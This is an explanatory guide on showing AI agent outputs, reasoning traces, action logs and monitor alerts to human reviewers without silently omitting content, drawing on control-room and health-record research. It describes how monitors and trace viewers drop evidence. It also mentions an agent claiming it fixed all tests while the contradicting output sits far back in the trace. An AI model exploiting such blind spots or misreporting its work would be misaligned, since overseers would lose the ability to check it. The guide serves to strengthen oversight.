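# Showing AI outputs, reasoning traces and alerts to human reviewers without hiding content

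## What reviewers look at and how content gets hidden

In human review of AI systems, people called reviewers check what a system has produced or done, then approve it, reject it, rate it or pass it to someone else. A reviewer's screen shows a small part of what a modern AI system generates. The rest is further down the page, behind a click, in another file, or not available at all. The people who build the interface therefore determine much of what a reviewer can find, sometimes without meaning to.

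Much of this material now comes from agents. A chatbot answers a question with text. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes an agent as a system that takes a goal in plain language, turns it into a plan and carries the plan out in other software. An agent combines a large language model, which generates text, with software that acts on that text. The model makes tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as run a command, search the web or edit a file. In an example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model reasons and requests a tool named get_weather, the surrounding software returns "20°C, sunny", and the model writes its answer.

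### Outputs, reasoning traces, action logs and alerts

The output is what the user asked for, such as an answer, a report or a changed program. It is often all that people see. *AgentClick* (2026), which describes a review interface for coding agents, states that current agent systems hide the steps by default and show only the final output.

The trace is the record of the agent's run behind an output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current systems include in it: an overview of the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the motives for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots of the browser. The reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the part of the trace in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning. The action log is the part that lists the tool calls, with the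 exact arguments the model passed and the results that came back. Some interfaces separate these parts visually. *AgentGUI* (2026), for example, uses distinct visual cues for reasoning, generated text, tool requests and tool responses. Raw logs, according to *AgentStepper* (2026), run prompts, responses, tool calls and tool outputs together in one long sequence, often in data formats not designed for reading.

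Alerts come from monitors, which are programs, often other AI models, that read traces and flag anything that deserves a person's attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simple optional monitor. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that a side agent rereads the conversation from time to time and posts a short note if it finds something the user may have missed, such as a result that may be wrong. The side agent reads only the main model's context, the text that model has in front of it, so it can't catch anything in a line that never reached the main model. The automated manager in *AgentGUI* can draw on more, because it gathers evidence from the agent's working files as well as the transcript.

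### One tool result on its way to the screen

Suppose an agent changes a program and then runs its tests. The run prints 12,000 lines of about 60 characters, and one line reports a failure that matters. These figures are illustrative, but the limits below come from real products. Vendors' documentation describes how software should behave and contains no measurements of reviewers.

The software never records some content in the place where the reviewer looks. Claude Code lets its main agent hand work to a subagent, which has its own conversation. According to Anthropic, the main conversation receives only the subagent's final result, without the tool calls and outputs in between. If a subagent ran the tests, a reviewer of the main record finds a remark about them but none of the 12,000 lines of output. Bugs can cause similar gaps. Anthropic's release notes list a fix for one that hid a user's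 messages from a subagent's transcript and attributed them to the parent AI. A gap in the record can look like a mistake by the agent, so the interface in *LEDGER* (2026) keeps the recording software's logs next to the trace to let reviewers tell agent errors from tracing errors.

The software cuts other content when storing it. Claude Code writes a command's output to a working file and by default reads back up to 30,000 characters. If the command fails, the model receives an excerpt from those characters, which in the example cover about 500 of the 12,000 lines. If the command succeeds and its result is too long, the model receives a preview and a file path. If the trace stores only what the model received, the reviewer also sees only the excerpt or preview.

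A separate log store may then cut the text again. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting records from running software. MrAlias (2024), a contributor to the project, quotes its rule that logging libraries must truncate any text value longer than a set limit. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets no limit by default, so whether text is cut depends on whoever configured the system. As of 2024, New Relic, a company that stores such records, cut text values at 4,095 characters, or about 68 lines of the test run.

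Filtering rules also hide content. Claude Code's search tool skips files on a project's ignore list, so an empty result shows only that the remaining files have no match. Other filters affect only the display. Anthropic hid one class of routine completion messages by default but left them visible in a more detailed mode. On many newer Claude models, reasoning blocks come back with an empty text field by default, and a developer has to request the text.

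The developer then gets a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model can also condense tool results. For most web pages, Claude Code uses a separate model call to extract the content specified in a prompt, and the main agent sees the extract instead of the page. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design".

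The remaining losses happen on the screen itself:

- The layout truncates a line or a table cell that is wider than its column. This does most damage to structured data in compact form, where the whole result may be one very long line and the visible part is its first hundred characters or so.
- The interface folds a result into a short line that opens on request. In the fullscreen mode of Claude Code, Anthropic explains, a click on a collapsed tool result shows the full output. A quieter view reduces a session to the last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls and the final response.
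- The reviewer scrolls, or new material arrives, and content leaves the window. Claude Code then shows a count, such as "3 new messages".
- The content is present but the software has not rendered it. Fullscreen mode draws only the messages currently visible, so the terminal's own search function does not see the conversation. A reviewer who searches for the word "failed" that way gets no match from a session full of failures, unless he first presses a key that writes the whole conversation into the terminal. Characters with no visible form, such as zero-width spaces, are another case.

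One result can pass through several of these cuts, and a looser limit later on cannot restore text that an earlier one removed. Pydantic's *Tool Output Limits* documentation describes a component for building agents in Python that can save a complete copy of what it receives but cannot recover text the command tool has already removed.

### Announced and silent omission

No screen can show 12,000 lines at once, so some material will always be out of view. An omission is announced if the display marks it, for example with a folded line or a count of unseen messages, and silent if it does not.

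Two reviewers might see the same 500 lines of a longer test output, but only the first sees an omission marker, a note at the cut that gives the number of missing lines and the file that holds them. She can open the file, search it, or withhold approval until someone has done so. The second reviewer sees no failure in the 500 lines, then sees the agent's next step, and concludes that the tests passed. He could open the same file but has no reason to. Extra time or diligence would help him little, because he would spend it on the 500 lines he already has.

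Without a notice, each kind of loss looks like something ordinary:

| Where content drops out | What the reviewer sees without a notice | Does the content still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | A run with fewer steps | No, or only in another record |
| Cut when stored | A log that ends early | Only if someone kept a copy |
| Filtered by a rule | A shorter list | Usually, at a more detailed level |
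| Summarised | A complete-looking account | Only if someone kept the original |
| Truncated by the layout | A short value | Yes |
| Folded | A step with no details | Yes |
| Scrolled out of view | A full window | Yes |
| Present but not rendered | Blank space, or a search with no match | Yes |

Announcing an omission is separate from keeping the omitted content recoverable. By default, the Pydantic component saves a long result in full and gives the model a preview with directions for reading the rest. Its truncation and summary modes keep no copy, but they add a notice telling the model to rerun the original tool. This is a weaker remedy because a second run may not print the same lines. In Claude Code, the unrendered conversation is fully recoverable, but nothing in the empty search result indicates that. In an unconfirmed 2026 bug report, *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell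 tool*, a user of Cursor's command-line coding agent says the tool cuts output above 20,000 characters but saves a full copy only from 40,000, so the text cut from outputs between those lengths is lost.

Notices also fail in less obvious ways. When the Pydantic component has too little room for both the text and a complete marker, it keeps the text and drops the marker. New Relic records each cut as a separate error entry, which doesn't help a reviewer looking at the shortened value. Many notices are written for the model, so builders have to check that they also appear on the reviewer's screen. Developers can sometimes choose whether to show a notice at all. Some reasoning from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived encrypted, and AWS's *Thinking encryption* mentions the options of filtering those blocks out of the display or explaining to users that some reasoning is encrypted.

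The most misleading omissions look like evidence that something is absent. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" when it could not process a search pattern, even when the text existed. The web extraction step carries a similar risk today. Anthropic warns that if it reports that a page does not mention something, the reason may only be that the prompt did not ask about it.

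### Why the answer is not to show everything

The obvious cure for hidden content is to hide nothing, and simple arithmetic shows the price. Take the 12,000 lines again, on a window of 50 lines:

12,000 lines ÷ 50 lines per screenful = 240 screenfuls

240 screenfuls × 20 seconds = 4,800 seconds = 80 minutes

The 20 seconds are an assumption, and they allow only 0.4 seconds per line, which is enough for skimming but too little for reading. Even at that pace, ten such results would take more than 13 hours. A taller window would not reduce the total, because a reviewer who needs 0.4 seconds per line needs 80 minutes at any window height. A small window adds a different difficulty, called the keyhole effect. At any moment, 11,950 of the lines are out of view, and the reviewer has to remember or guess what is in them. Monitors spare people from reading whole traces, but their alerts may not fit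 on the screen either.

Cutting the result to 500 lines reduces the reading time to 200 seconds but removes about 96 percent of the text. If the failure were equally likely to be on any line, the excerpt would contain it about one time in 24. Errors in real test output tend to come last, so an excerpt that keeps the end will do much better than chance. The odds still depend on where someone decided to cut and whether they foresaw this kind of failure.

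Every design for review has to balance showing too much against showing too little. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that a list of steps full enough to expose errors is overwhelmingly verbose, while a summary of the process can hide errors in its execution. Passi and Singh argue that an agent loses much of its practical value if people must review every action, but that oversight becomes nominal if they see too little.

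An incident in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed shows how a short view can make flawed work look sound. An agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The researchers expected it to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's. The output file was tidy and its values fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the error only when they went through the steps that had produced the file.

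## What research on small viewing areas has found

Nuclear power plant operators had to work through small viewing areas long before anyone reviewed an AI agent. In older control rooms, every gauge, switch and alarm light has a fixed place on a long panel, and operators walk along it to check the plant. In computer-based control rooms, seated operators call up the same information on a few screens, from hundreds or thousands of display pages. David Woods, who studies human error in complex systems, called this the keyhole effect. Operators have to know what information exists, where it is and how to get to it, and they have to fetch it piece by piece, whereas the old panels showed everything at once.

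### The work of getting at hidden information

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (NUREG/CR-6690, 2002) is a two-volume study by O'Hara, Brown and colleagues of how people cope with small viewing areas. They separate an operator's primary tasks, such as monitoring steam flow or starting pumps, from five interface management tasks, which are actions directed at the screen instead of the plant. The last column of the table gives a counterpart to each of the five in the review of AI traces, which the study did not cover.

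| Task | What a plant operator does | Counterpart in trace review |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring | Sets up a workstation, for example by assigning functions to a display | Chooses which panels open at the start |
| Navigating | Finds and retrieves a particular display or control | Opens a folded tool result |
| Arranging | Adjusts the view within a page or across windows | Scrolls, or puts two steps side by side |
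| Interrogating | Checks the state of the interface, such as where a page sits among the others | Checks whether a filter is on |
| Automating | Sets up shortcuts for the other four tasks | Saves a search for failed steps |

O'Hara and colleagues drew on published research, interviews, visits to working plants and two simulator studies. The interviewees included designers from three reactor vendors, an anaesthesiologist and a manager from a financial institution. The researchers say they visited seven facilities but describe three sites: two nuclear plants outside the United States and an American chemical facility with three plants. At each site they interviewed staff and watched operators fetch displays and work through scenarios. They acknowledge that very few studies had examined the question directly in complex workplaces, so much of their evidence comes from interviews with operators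 and observation of their work.

### Two ways the main task suffers

To do a task well, a person needs enough attention and memory, and enough information. O'Hara and colleagues took this distinction from earlier psychological theory and derived two effects from it.

In the resource-limited effect, navigation uses up attention that the main task needs. A designer at one of the nuclear plants described a simulation in which an operator lost his way among the display pages for about 20 minutes. A supervisor came to help, and the two tried to explain the values on the screen without noticing that they were looking at the wrong display. Elm and Woods saw something similar in 1985, when they moved plant procedures from paper to a menu-based computer system and tested it in a simulated accident. Experienced operators, writers of the paper procedures and people who knew the software all got lost.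 Some had diagnosed the fault and knew the right response but could not find the steps for it.

Getting lost is the extreme case of difficulty with navigation. In a small experiment by Schryver (1994), six people retrieved plant readings from a network of displays and rated their workload. The ratings supported the claim that navigation adds mental work, but they don't show whether it leads to more mistakes. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that the resource-limited effect was real but that nobody knew which interface features caused it.

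In the data-limited effect, people avoid navigating so that it doesn't interfere with their main task. They work with what is already on the screen, and their performance suffers if something they need is on another page. O'Hara and colleagues had expected navigation to distract operators, and they describe the evidence that operators avoid it as perhaps their most significant finding.

One simulator study compared ways of showing alarms to six two-person crews of professional operators. Under heavy workload, some operators stopped scrolling when the alarm list was longer than one screen. In the other simulator study, five crews handled simulated plant disturbances with a new set of computer displays. They chose a group of trend plots at the start, left them up and rarely opened anything else. Operators said they could not spare the time to set up a new plot during an emergency.

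Staff at one of the nuclear plants described the same habit in ordinary work. Their system had more than 1,100 displays, but experienced operators called up a favourite set at the beginning of a shift and usually left it there until they needed something else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published interview notes give an estimate of 20 to 25 display changes in a normal 11-hour shift, or roughly one every half hour, and 50 to 60 in a busy one. Operators therefore saw only a small part of the available material during a shift, though they did not necessarily miss anything, since a well-chosen set may hold what a shift needs.

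In hospitals, physicians who received a flexible, computer-based patient monitor arranged the important variables in windows they could see together, and then left the windows alone. O'Hara and colleagues repeatedly found that people don't keep rearranging such displays to suit the moment, although the designers assume they will.

Time pressure does not fully explain operators' reluctance to navigate, because O'Hara and colleagues also saw it when workload was low. Some operators did not know where to look, and others had never learned how to configure a display. Operators often said that training in these skills was poor or absent. Some at the chemical facility waited for an alarm before interacting with the plant at all, which management discouraged.

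The amount of harm that follows is much less certain. O'Hara and colleagues did not settle how well operators can do their main task if they skip navigation. To judge the safety risk, they had a team of specialists assess an imaginary plant that replaced its conventional panels with computer displays. The team judged the change "likely to be potentially safety significant". However, a "likely" on any one of seven questions was enough for that verdict, and O'Hara and colleagues stress that it does not mean such control rooms are unsafe.

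The two effects also make it less useful to tell people to look harder. An operator who opens every relevant page avoids the data-limited effect but uses more attention to navigate. An interface helps with both effects only if it reduces the navigation the task requires or makes each step easier.

### Why hidden information stays unread

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study gives three reasons why an operator may fail to retrieve something important, and the site visits supply cases of each:

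- **He does not know that it is there.** A senior operator who also trained others said that colleagues were often unaware, or had forgotten, that the system held certain kinds of information. When they needed a wiring diagram, some looked up a component's number on a paper drawing and used it to find the right display.
- **He knows that it is there but misjudges its importance.** An operator at one chemical plant received a series of alarms, apparently took them for nuisance alarms and did not open the displays that would have explained them. He missed the early stages of a serious cascading failure, which an operator on the next shift detected.
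- **He chooses not to fetch it.** This may be because he is busy or because he dislikes navigating. Fetching something can also cost him what he already has. In the alarm study, operators did not want to remove a trend plot from the screen to make room for another page of alarms.

An extra step or a short delay can be enough to discourage people from opening a page. At the plant with 1,100 displays, opening a page through the menus took an extra step and could add a delay of up to six seconds. Operators generally preferred to walk to another screen that had a dedicated button for the page.

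An omission marker addresses some of the three reasons better than others. In the 12,000-line test run cut to 500 lines, the marker "11,500 lines omitted" shows the reviewer that something is missing, but she still has to guess whether it matters. If the marker also shows that the omitted part contains a reported failure, she has a reason to open it. She may still decline if the full text loads slowly or replaces the step she was reading. The interface could open the text beside that step instead.

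### Experiments with split information and small windows

Workplace observations show that people avoid hidden material, but such observations are a poor way to isolate the effect of a small viewing area on accuracy. The experiments that O'Hara and colleagues review isolate this effect better, because all the participants had defined questions with right answers.

Vincow and Wickens (1993) asked people questions about gas and electricity suppliers, which they answered from tables of costs and quantities. The two values needed for a question were either in the same table or in separate ones. Separating the values made no difference to accuracy on simple comparisons, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points on calculations such as multiplication or division. For these, participants had to remember one value while they looked for the second and then combine the two, and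 searching interfered with their memory of the first.

Participants in that experiment could see everything by turning their heads. O'Hara and colleagues reason that scrolling or zooming would be more disruptive, because the reader also has to plan and carry out each move. That is plausible, but Vincow and Wickens did not test it.

Seidler and Wickens (1992) studied something closer to the keyhole effect, using a database in which people moved between screens through menus. The more screens there were between two items, the longer people took to reach the second and the less accurately they combined it with the first. In a follow-up experiment, participants could choose to use two adjacent screens instead of one. With one screen, questions that required combining two items took longer than questions that required the same amount of navigation but no combining. People paused at each menu choice,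 had to remind themselves more often where they were going, and made more mistakes. With two screens, combining items no longer took extra time. Because participants chose how many screens to use, some of the difference may reflect who chose one screen and who chose two.

People do not always use extra screen space well. In a further experiment, pilots used two screens to monitor a changing altitude reading and look up information in a menu system. Using both screens for the lookup reduced how much they had to remember but hid the altitude. The pilots tended to keep the altitude on one screen even when it changed slowly, and even when the experimenters had given the lookup task priority, and this made their lookup performance worse. Wickens and Seidler recommended training people to divide up the available screens, because they do not necessarily learn good strategies from experience.

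The way a screen is divided can matter as much as its size. Hsu and Shen compared two monitors, two windows side by side and two overlapping windows. People were slower with overlapping windows and about 8 to 12 percent less accurate. The physical distance between pieces of information mattered less than the need to manage the windows. In the simulator study of plant disturbances, however, crews sometimes covered one display with another, and observers saw no resulting problems. Those crews chose what to cover, which may explain the difference.

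In *An Evaluation of Visual Search Behavior on a Cathode Ray Tube*, Granda (1978) had ten US Army soldiers search for memorised digits in a field of letters and digits, 20 rows by 50 columns. They saw the field through a window 20 columns wide and 5, 7, 9, 11 or 13 rows high, and moved around it with arrow keys. Each soldier made 30 searches of up to four minutes.

Window size had no statistically significant effect on the share of targets the soldiers found, but soldiers with smaller windows took longer to bring the whole field into view. Granda attributed this to the extra key presses. Covering the field takes at least 12 views with a five-row window and at least six with a 13-row window.

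The absence of an effect on accuracy in Granda's study is weaker evidence than it looks. Each soldier searched only once with the smallest window and once with the largest, because the design concentrated on the sizes in between. Even the largest window showed only about a quarter of the field, so nobody searched with the whole field in view. The task also demanded little memory. A soldier could recognise a target digit without remembering what earlier windows had shown, and the studies with tables and menus suggest that splitting information does most harm when people have to combine it.

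The way the arrow keys moved the view did make a difference. For five soldiers, pressing the down arrow moved the window down the field. For the other five, the arrows moved the field behind the window, so the down arrow revealed what was above. Those who moved the window found 90.2 percent of the targets, compared with 82.0 percent for those who moved the field. They also took longer to see the whole field, 177 seconds rather than 161, and more often tried to move past its edge. With five people in each group, individual differences could explain some of these results.

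The soldiers also often stopped searching with 30 to 60 seconds left, usually after they had seen almost the whole field and reported at least a few targets. In the later searches, they found a smaller share of the targets when there were more of them. Finding a few targets apparently made them feel that they had finished.

For whole control rooms, the evidence on display area comes from visits and interviews. One chemical plant gave each operator four screens, so alarms had to be shown in summary displays for groups of variables. O'Hara and colleagues report that this contributed to an operator not noticing a cascading failure, and that he might have caught it sooner with more screens. At another plant in the same facility, each operator had eight screens. Management planned to provide 10, and a senior operator wanted 14 so that some could show key displays permanently while others were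 used for looking things up.

O'Hara and colleagues found no sign of a shortage at the nuclear plant that had kept many fixed controls and indicators alongside its screens. The other nuclear plant had a wall panel showing an overview and key values. The researchers thought the panel partly made up for the small screens, but the plant was still in testing when they visited, and they did not know how crews would use the panel in normal operation. Nobody compared the same crews with and without the panel.

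### The price of a fuller screen

Designers can reduce navigation by putting more on each page. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study calls such pages mass-data displays and reports that new users find them crowded and dislike them. Earlier research by Roth, Lin and colleagues found that operators could come to like these displays, and work well with them, as they gained experience. A short trial with newcomers could therefore lead a builder to reject a dense layout that would have served regular users.

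Experience cannot remove every problem caused by dense displays. According to Wickens and Carswell's proximity compatibility principle, placing items close together makes them easier to combine but makes it harder to pick one out. Two figures that a reader must compare belong side by side, but an unrelated third figure next to them makes them harder to find.

Granda varied the number of non-target characters from 180 to 980, which nearly filled the field. The soldiers took longer to search the fuller fields, but they did not find steadily fewer targets. They did better with the sparsest and most crowded fields than with those in between. Granda suggested that they may have scanned the crowded fields more carefully. They also made fewer mistakes at the edges of the fuller fields, perhaps because a sparse field gave them too little to guide their search.

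Whether an item is clutter can also depend on how busy the reader is. In field studies of air traffic control by Sperandio (1978), controllers with one to three aircraft worked out the best path for each. With four to six, they steered pilots towards standard speeds and paths. With more than six, they held aircraft in stacks and fed them into a single stream. As traffic grew, the controllers gave up lesser aims, such as saving fuel and making the descent comfortable, to concentrate on preventing collisions. Information about passenger comfort, which was useful when they had few aircraft, then became a distraction.

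A reader can therefore fail to reach the item that matters whether the screen is full or shows too little. Summaries can also cause this. The alarm summaries at the chemical plant saved space by reporting on groups of variables, but they hid the individual variables that would have shown an operator the failure earlier.

### From control rooms to AI traces

None of these studies involved AI output, and the experiments used tables, menus and scattered characters instead of long passages of reasoning. Their figures therefore can't be used to decide whether a trace viewer should show 20 lines or 60, or to estimate how many errors a reviewer would miss at either size.

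People have trouble combining information from separate places, and this is the finding most likely to hold for traces. It appeared in several experiments, and it follows from limits of memory that reviewers share with pilots. Much of trace review involves combining information in this way. For example, an agent may claim in its final answer that it fixed every failing test, while the test output that would confirm this is 40 steps earlier. The reviewer has to remember the claim, find the output and compare the two. If the interface shows the claim next to the output, the reviewer doesn't have to search. Distance should matter less when the reviewer only needs to look up one fact, such as the name of the file the agent changed.

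The data-limited effect probably applies to reviewers too, though its strength is uncertain. Reviewers who see a trace as a list of folded steps will probably judge many steps by their one-line descriptions. A reviewer can take as long as she likes over a finished trace, whereas a plant keeps changing while its operator looks for a page. Someone who supervises a running agent or has a long queue of traces to clear is under time pressure more like the operator's. Even reviewers who have time may not open the steps, since plant operators were reluctant to navigate on quiet shifts too.

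Fixed positions helped operators because each gauge always showed the same quantity. A trace viewer can likewise keep the final output, the changed files and the failed steps in fixed places, but the decisive sentence may be anywhere in a run's text. Operators also had years to learn their displays and still forgot that some existed, while a reviewer sees each trace for the first time.

Unlike gauges, text can be searched, but reviewers may not use the search tools they are given. Watts (1994), also reviewed by O'Hara and colleagues, watched people use spreadsheets that could run to 50 screens. They added headings and bold lines as landmarks, and copied distant values next to each other to compare them without moving around. They did not use the Find, Goto and Zoom commands provided for quick navigation. A reviewer who does search can find only the words she thinks of. Granda's soldiers knew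 exactly which digits to look for, but a reviewer may be looking for a wrong assumption in a well-written paragraph where no word marks the mistake.

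## Shortening a long output so that every cut is visible

A shortened display in an electronic health record can mislead a careful reader. Suppose the header has room for two allergies and the patient has four. A doctor who sees "latex, peanuts" and nothing else has no reason to look further, even if the third entry is the drug she is about to prescribe. A list for choosing drugs can mislead in a similar way. Morphine solution comes in strengths of 10 mg and 100 mg per 5 ml. If the list cuts off both entries after "morphine sulfate 10", the doctor sees two identical lines for doses that differ tenfold.

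Those two cases are illustrations, but investigators have traced real delays in diagnosis to information that was in the record but out of sight. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays in the US Veterans Affairs Health Care System* (2020) pools root cause analyses, the investigations hospitals carry out after something goes wrong. Clinicians missed additions to radiology reports and clinic notes because the additions were at the bottom of the screen. Some abnormal findings appeared in the body of a radiology report but not in its short conclusion. Other information was among hundreds of pages of scanned documents.

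The missed additions most resemble an unmarked cut, because a report that fills the screen can look complete. The study is qualitative, and root cause analyses start from a known failure. They can show how a delay happened, but not how often clinicians miss or find such additions.

Reports of display faults also need checking. Staff at the US Veterans Health Administration can voluntarily report concerns about its record system. *Teamwork and Patient Safety in Intensive Care Units* describes how an analyst reviews the system's logs and discusses the case with human factors specialists, and the team then tries to recreate the problem. Someone investigating a complaint about a trace viewer would need similar information, including the size of the reviewer's window and which parts were folded.

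Research on health records describes display fragmentation, a problem close to the keyhole effect. According to *Characterizing and Visualizing Display and Task Fragmentation in the Electronic Health Record*, earlier studies often described it in general terms, such as violated design principles or dissatisfied users. This evidence therefore gives a good reason to mark cuts, but no estimate of how much harm a marker prevents.

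### A budget of rows

A builder can shorten an output in four steps:

1. **Fix a row budget.** A row is one line of the window after long lines have wrapped. In a window 100 characters wide, a single line of 4,000 characters fills 40 rows, so a budget counted in lines of output can overflow.
2. **Choose what stays.** The opening lines often identify the command and its settings. The closing lines often hold the result. In an exercise for people who build coding agents, Vercel, a web hosting company, keeps the last 5,000 characters of a command's output because errors usually come at the end. A search for words such as "error" and "failed" can pick out lines from the middle.
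3. **Put an omission marker at every cut.** The marker gives the number of missing lines, their position, anything the software knows about their content, and a way to open them.
4. **Keep the full text one action away.** A click or a key press should open the missing lines in place without losing the reviewer's position, because even a small extra step discourages people from looking, as it did in control rooms.

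A file path alone does not satisfy the fourth step. Anthropic says that Claude Code gives the model only a path and a preview, as it does for long command results, when a hook (a script the user has set to run at certain points) produces more than 50K of output. The model can read the file with one tool call, but a person who sees only the path has to copy it, switch to another program and find the right place.

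Suppose a command prints 1,000 lines and the interface can show only 40 rows. It uses one row for a header, 15 for the opening lines and 15 for the closing lines. A search matches lines 212, 407, 640 and 903. These four lines divide the middle of the output into five gaps, and each gap needs a marker.

| Rows | Content | Lines shown | Lines folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Header | – | – |
| 2–16 | Lines 1–15 | 15 | – |
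| 17 | Marker for lines 16–211 | – | 196 |
| 18 | Line 212 | 1 | – |
| 19 | Marker for lines 213–406 | – | 194 |
| 20 | Line 407 | 1 | – |
| 21 | Marker for lines 408–639 | – | 232 |
| 22 | Line 640 | 1 | – |
| 23 | Marker for lines 641–902 | – | 262 |
| 24 | Line 903 | 1 | – |
| 25 | Marker for lines 904–985 | – | 82 |
| 26–40 | Lines 986–1,000 | 15 | – |
| **Total: 40** | | **34** | **966** |

An isolated match takes up two rows, one for the line and one for the extra marker. Without the search, the same budget would hold a header, one marker and 38 lines from the beginning and end. The builder drops eight of those lines to show four from the middle. This is usually worthwhile for test output, where one failure in the middle can matter more than eight routine lines.

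If 60 lines match, 40 rows cannot hold them all. The header should then give the search terms and the count, such as "4 of 60 lines with 'error' or 'failed' shown", and each marker should give the number of matches in its gap. From the search terms, the reviewer can work out which kinds of failure the search could have missed. For example, a failure reported as "expected 3, got 4" contains neither word and stays folded.

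### An equation for what is missing

The counts on the screen should satisfy one equation:

shown + folded + unavailable = total

34 + 966 + 0 = 1,000

Shown lines are on the screen in full. Folded lines are out of view, but the reviewer can open them. Lines below the edge of a scrolling window also count as folded. Unavailable lines are part of the original output, but the interface cannot retrieve them. The header and markers do not count as lines of any kind, because they are not part of the output.

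The total must count every line the command printed, including any removed before the output reached the viewer. Suppose the command printed 1,200 lines and the tool that ran it kept 1,000. A viewer that counts only the lines it received will report 34 + 966 = 1,000, which leaves out the 200 lines the tool cut. The correct count is 34 + 966 + 200 = 1,200, and the viewer can produce it only if the tool passes on the original total along with the text. If the tool reports that it cut lines but not how many, the viewer should show the total as "more than 1,000".

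When a command is stopped before it finishes, nobody knows how many more lines it would have printed, so a viewer should label the output as stopped early. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops a background command whose output exceeds 5 GB and adds a note explaining why.

Content can also be saved but hard to reach. If Claude Code has compacted a conversation (condensed it to save space) and the user closes and resumes the session, the user can scroll up only as far as a row labelled "Conversation compacted". The earlier messages stay in a file on disk, and Anthropic advises the user to ask Claude to look up details there. This is convenient for ordinary work, but in a review the AI system under review would be selecting the evidence about its own conduct, so the reviewer needs a way to open the file directly.

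The same equation applies to characters within a line. If a column shows 100 characters of a 4,000-character line, a marker at the end of the visible text should show that 3,900 more are hidden.

Software can check these sums, but an excerpt of 34 blank lines would pass the check and be useless. The equation does not apply to a summary written by a model, because it rewrites the text and nobody can count which lines it leaves out.

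### What each way of shortening hides

The worked example combines several methods. Used alone on the same 1,000 lines and 40 rows, each method hides something different:

| Method | First screen | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | Lines 1–40 | 960 lines below, and the earlier lines once the reviewer moves on |
| Paging | Page 1 of 25 | Every other page, including the rest of a passage that crosses a page break |
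| Folding | A short label for each part | The content behind the labels |
| Cutting the end | Lines 1–39 and a marker | The last 961 lines, often including the result |
| Cutting the middle | 20 opening lines, a marker and 19 closing lines | 961 lines, which may include the cause of a failure |

Scrolling keeps the text in order, but the reviewer loses the context above the window. Claude Code reduces this problem with a header row that shows the most recent prompt that has scrolled off the top. Some of its lists also have rows such as "↓ N more" at the edge, and clicking one jumps to that end of the list.

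Paging gives every line a stable address, such as page 7, row 12, so two reviewers can easily discuss the same line. But it makes comparisons harder. If a command is at the bottom of page 3 and its result at the top of page 4, the reviewer has to remember one while reading the other.

Folding can make a long output very short, but each folded part needs a specific label, such as "Step 14: deleted 3 files in /srv/billing" instead of "Step 14".

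Cutting the end works well for a list sorted by importance but badly for command output. Cutting the middle usually preserves the outcome but can remove its explanation. For example, a test run may end by reporting 12 failures when all 12 came from one missing file, mentioned 600 lines earlier. In November 2026, Anthropic began cutting the middle of some messages to Claude. When a background command is longer than 1,000 characters, the notification about it now shows Claude only the start and end of the command. Claude started the command itself, so it needs the middle less. A person who has to judge the command needs all of it, because the middle may contain a separate instruction.

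### Text that must stay whole

Some values change their meaning when they lose a few characters, while the rest still looks complete.

| Field | Full text | After the cut | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | /srv/billing/production/config.yaml | /srv/billing/…/config.yaml | The reviewer thinks the agent changed the test copy |
| Address | accounts@northfield.example.net | accounts@northfield.example | He thinks the message went to a different organisation |
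| Amount | 1,250,000 | 1,250 | He approves a payment a thousand times larger than he thinks |
| Negation | Backup completed, but not for customer data | Backup completed | He thinks the customer data is safe |

The path is misleading even with an omission marker, because the marker hides the only part that differs between the two copies. The interface should therefore wrap these fields onto more rows instead of shortening them, and reserve those rows before it allocates space to anything else. If a list of paths is too long, the interface can leave out whole paths and show how many it omitted, but it should show every remaining path in full.

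When a protected field does not fit, the interface can prevent the action that depends on it. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked tool calls that a user can still approve. According to Anthropic's release notes, since October 30, 2026, users cannot approve a call from this list unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a terminal window that is too short.

Software can recognise most paths, addresses and amounts by their format. Negations are harder, because "not", "except" and "unless" can come anywhere in a sentence and may qualify something several lines away. For ordinary prose, the safest rule is to cut only between sentences. For logs, the interface can also show the lines on either side of each match. In the worked example, one extra line before and after each match would take eight rows. The builder could make room by showing 11 opening and 11 closing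 lines instead of 15 of each, so the screen would still show 34 lines and fold 966.

### Characters with no visible form

Text can be inside the window and still be invisible. Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems a number, also includes characters that only control layout. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that software does not draw these characters but uses them to decide where to break lines and in what order to display text. The Consortium's *Default Ignorable Code Points*, an older text from the standard, says that certain characters have no shape or width of their own, and that software should normally draw nothing for those it does not support.

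That rule suits someone reading a letter or a news article, but a reviewer needs to know that the invisible characters are there. A review display can mark each one with a small symbol, give a count for the line and offer a view that lists every character by number and name. The visible characters and the marked invisible ones should then add up to the total number of characters.

The display should flag such characters but keep them in the record. Many have legitimate uses, for example in text that mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew. A reviewer who sees a cleaned copy is also not checking what the agent wrote or received.

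Mixed writing directions can also make code appear in a misleading order. In *Unicode Source Code Handling*, Leroy and Davis (2024) recommend that editors and review tools divide each line into the units of the programming language, such as a name, a number or the text of a comment, and arrange them in one direction throughout the document. The tools then apply the usual rules for mixed-direction text only inside each unit. On a web page, the developer can do this by setting a direction on the element that holds each unit, and syntax highlighters often create these elements already.

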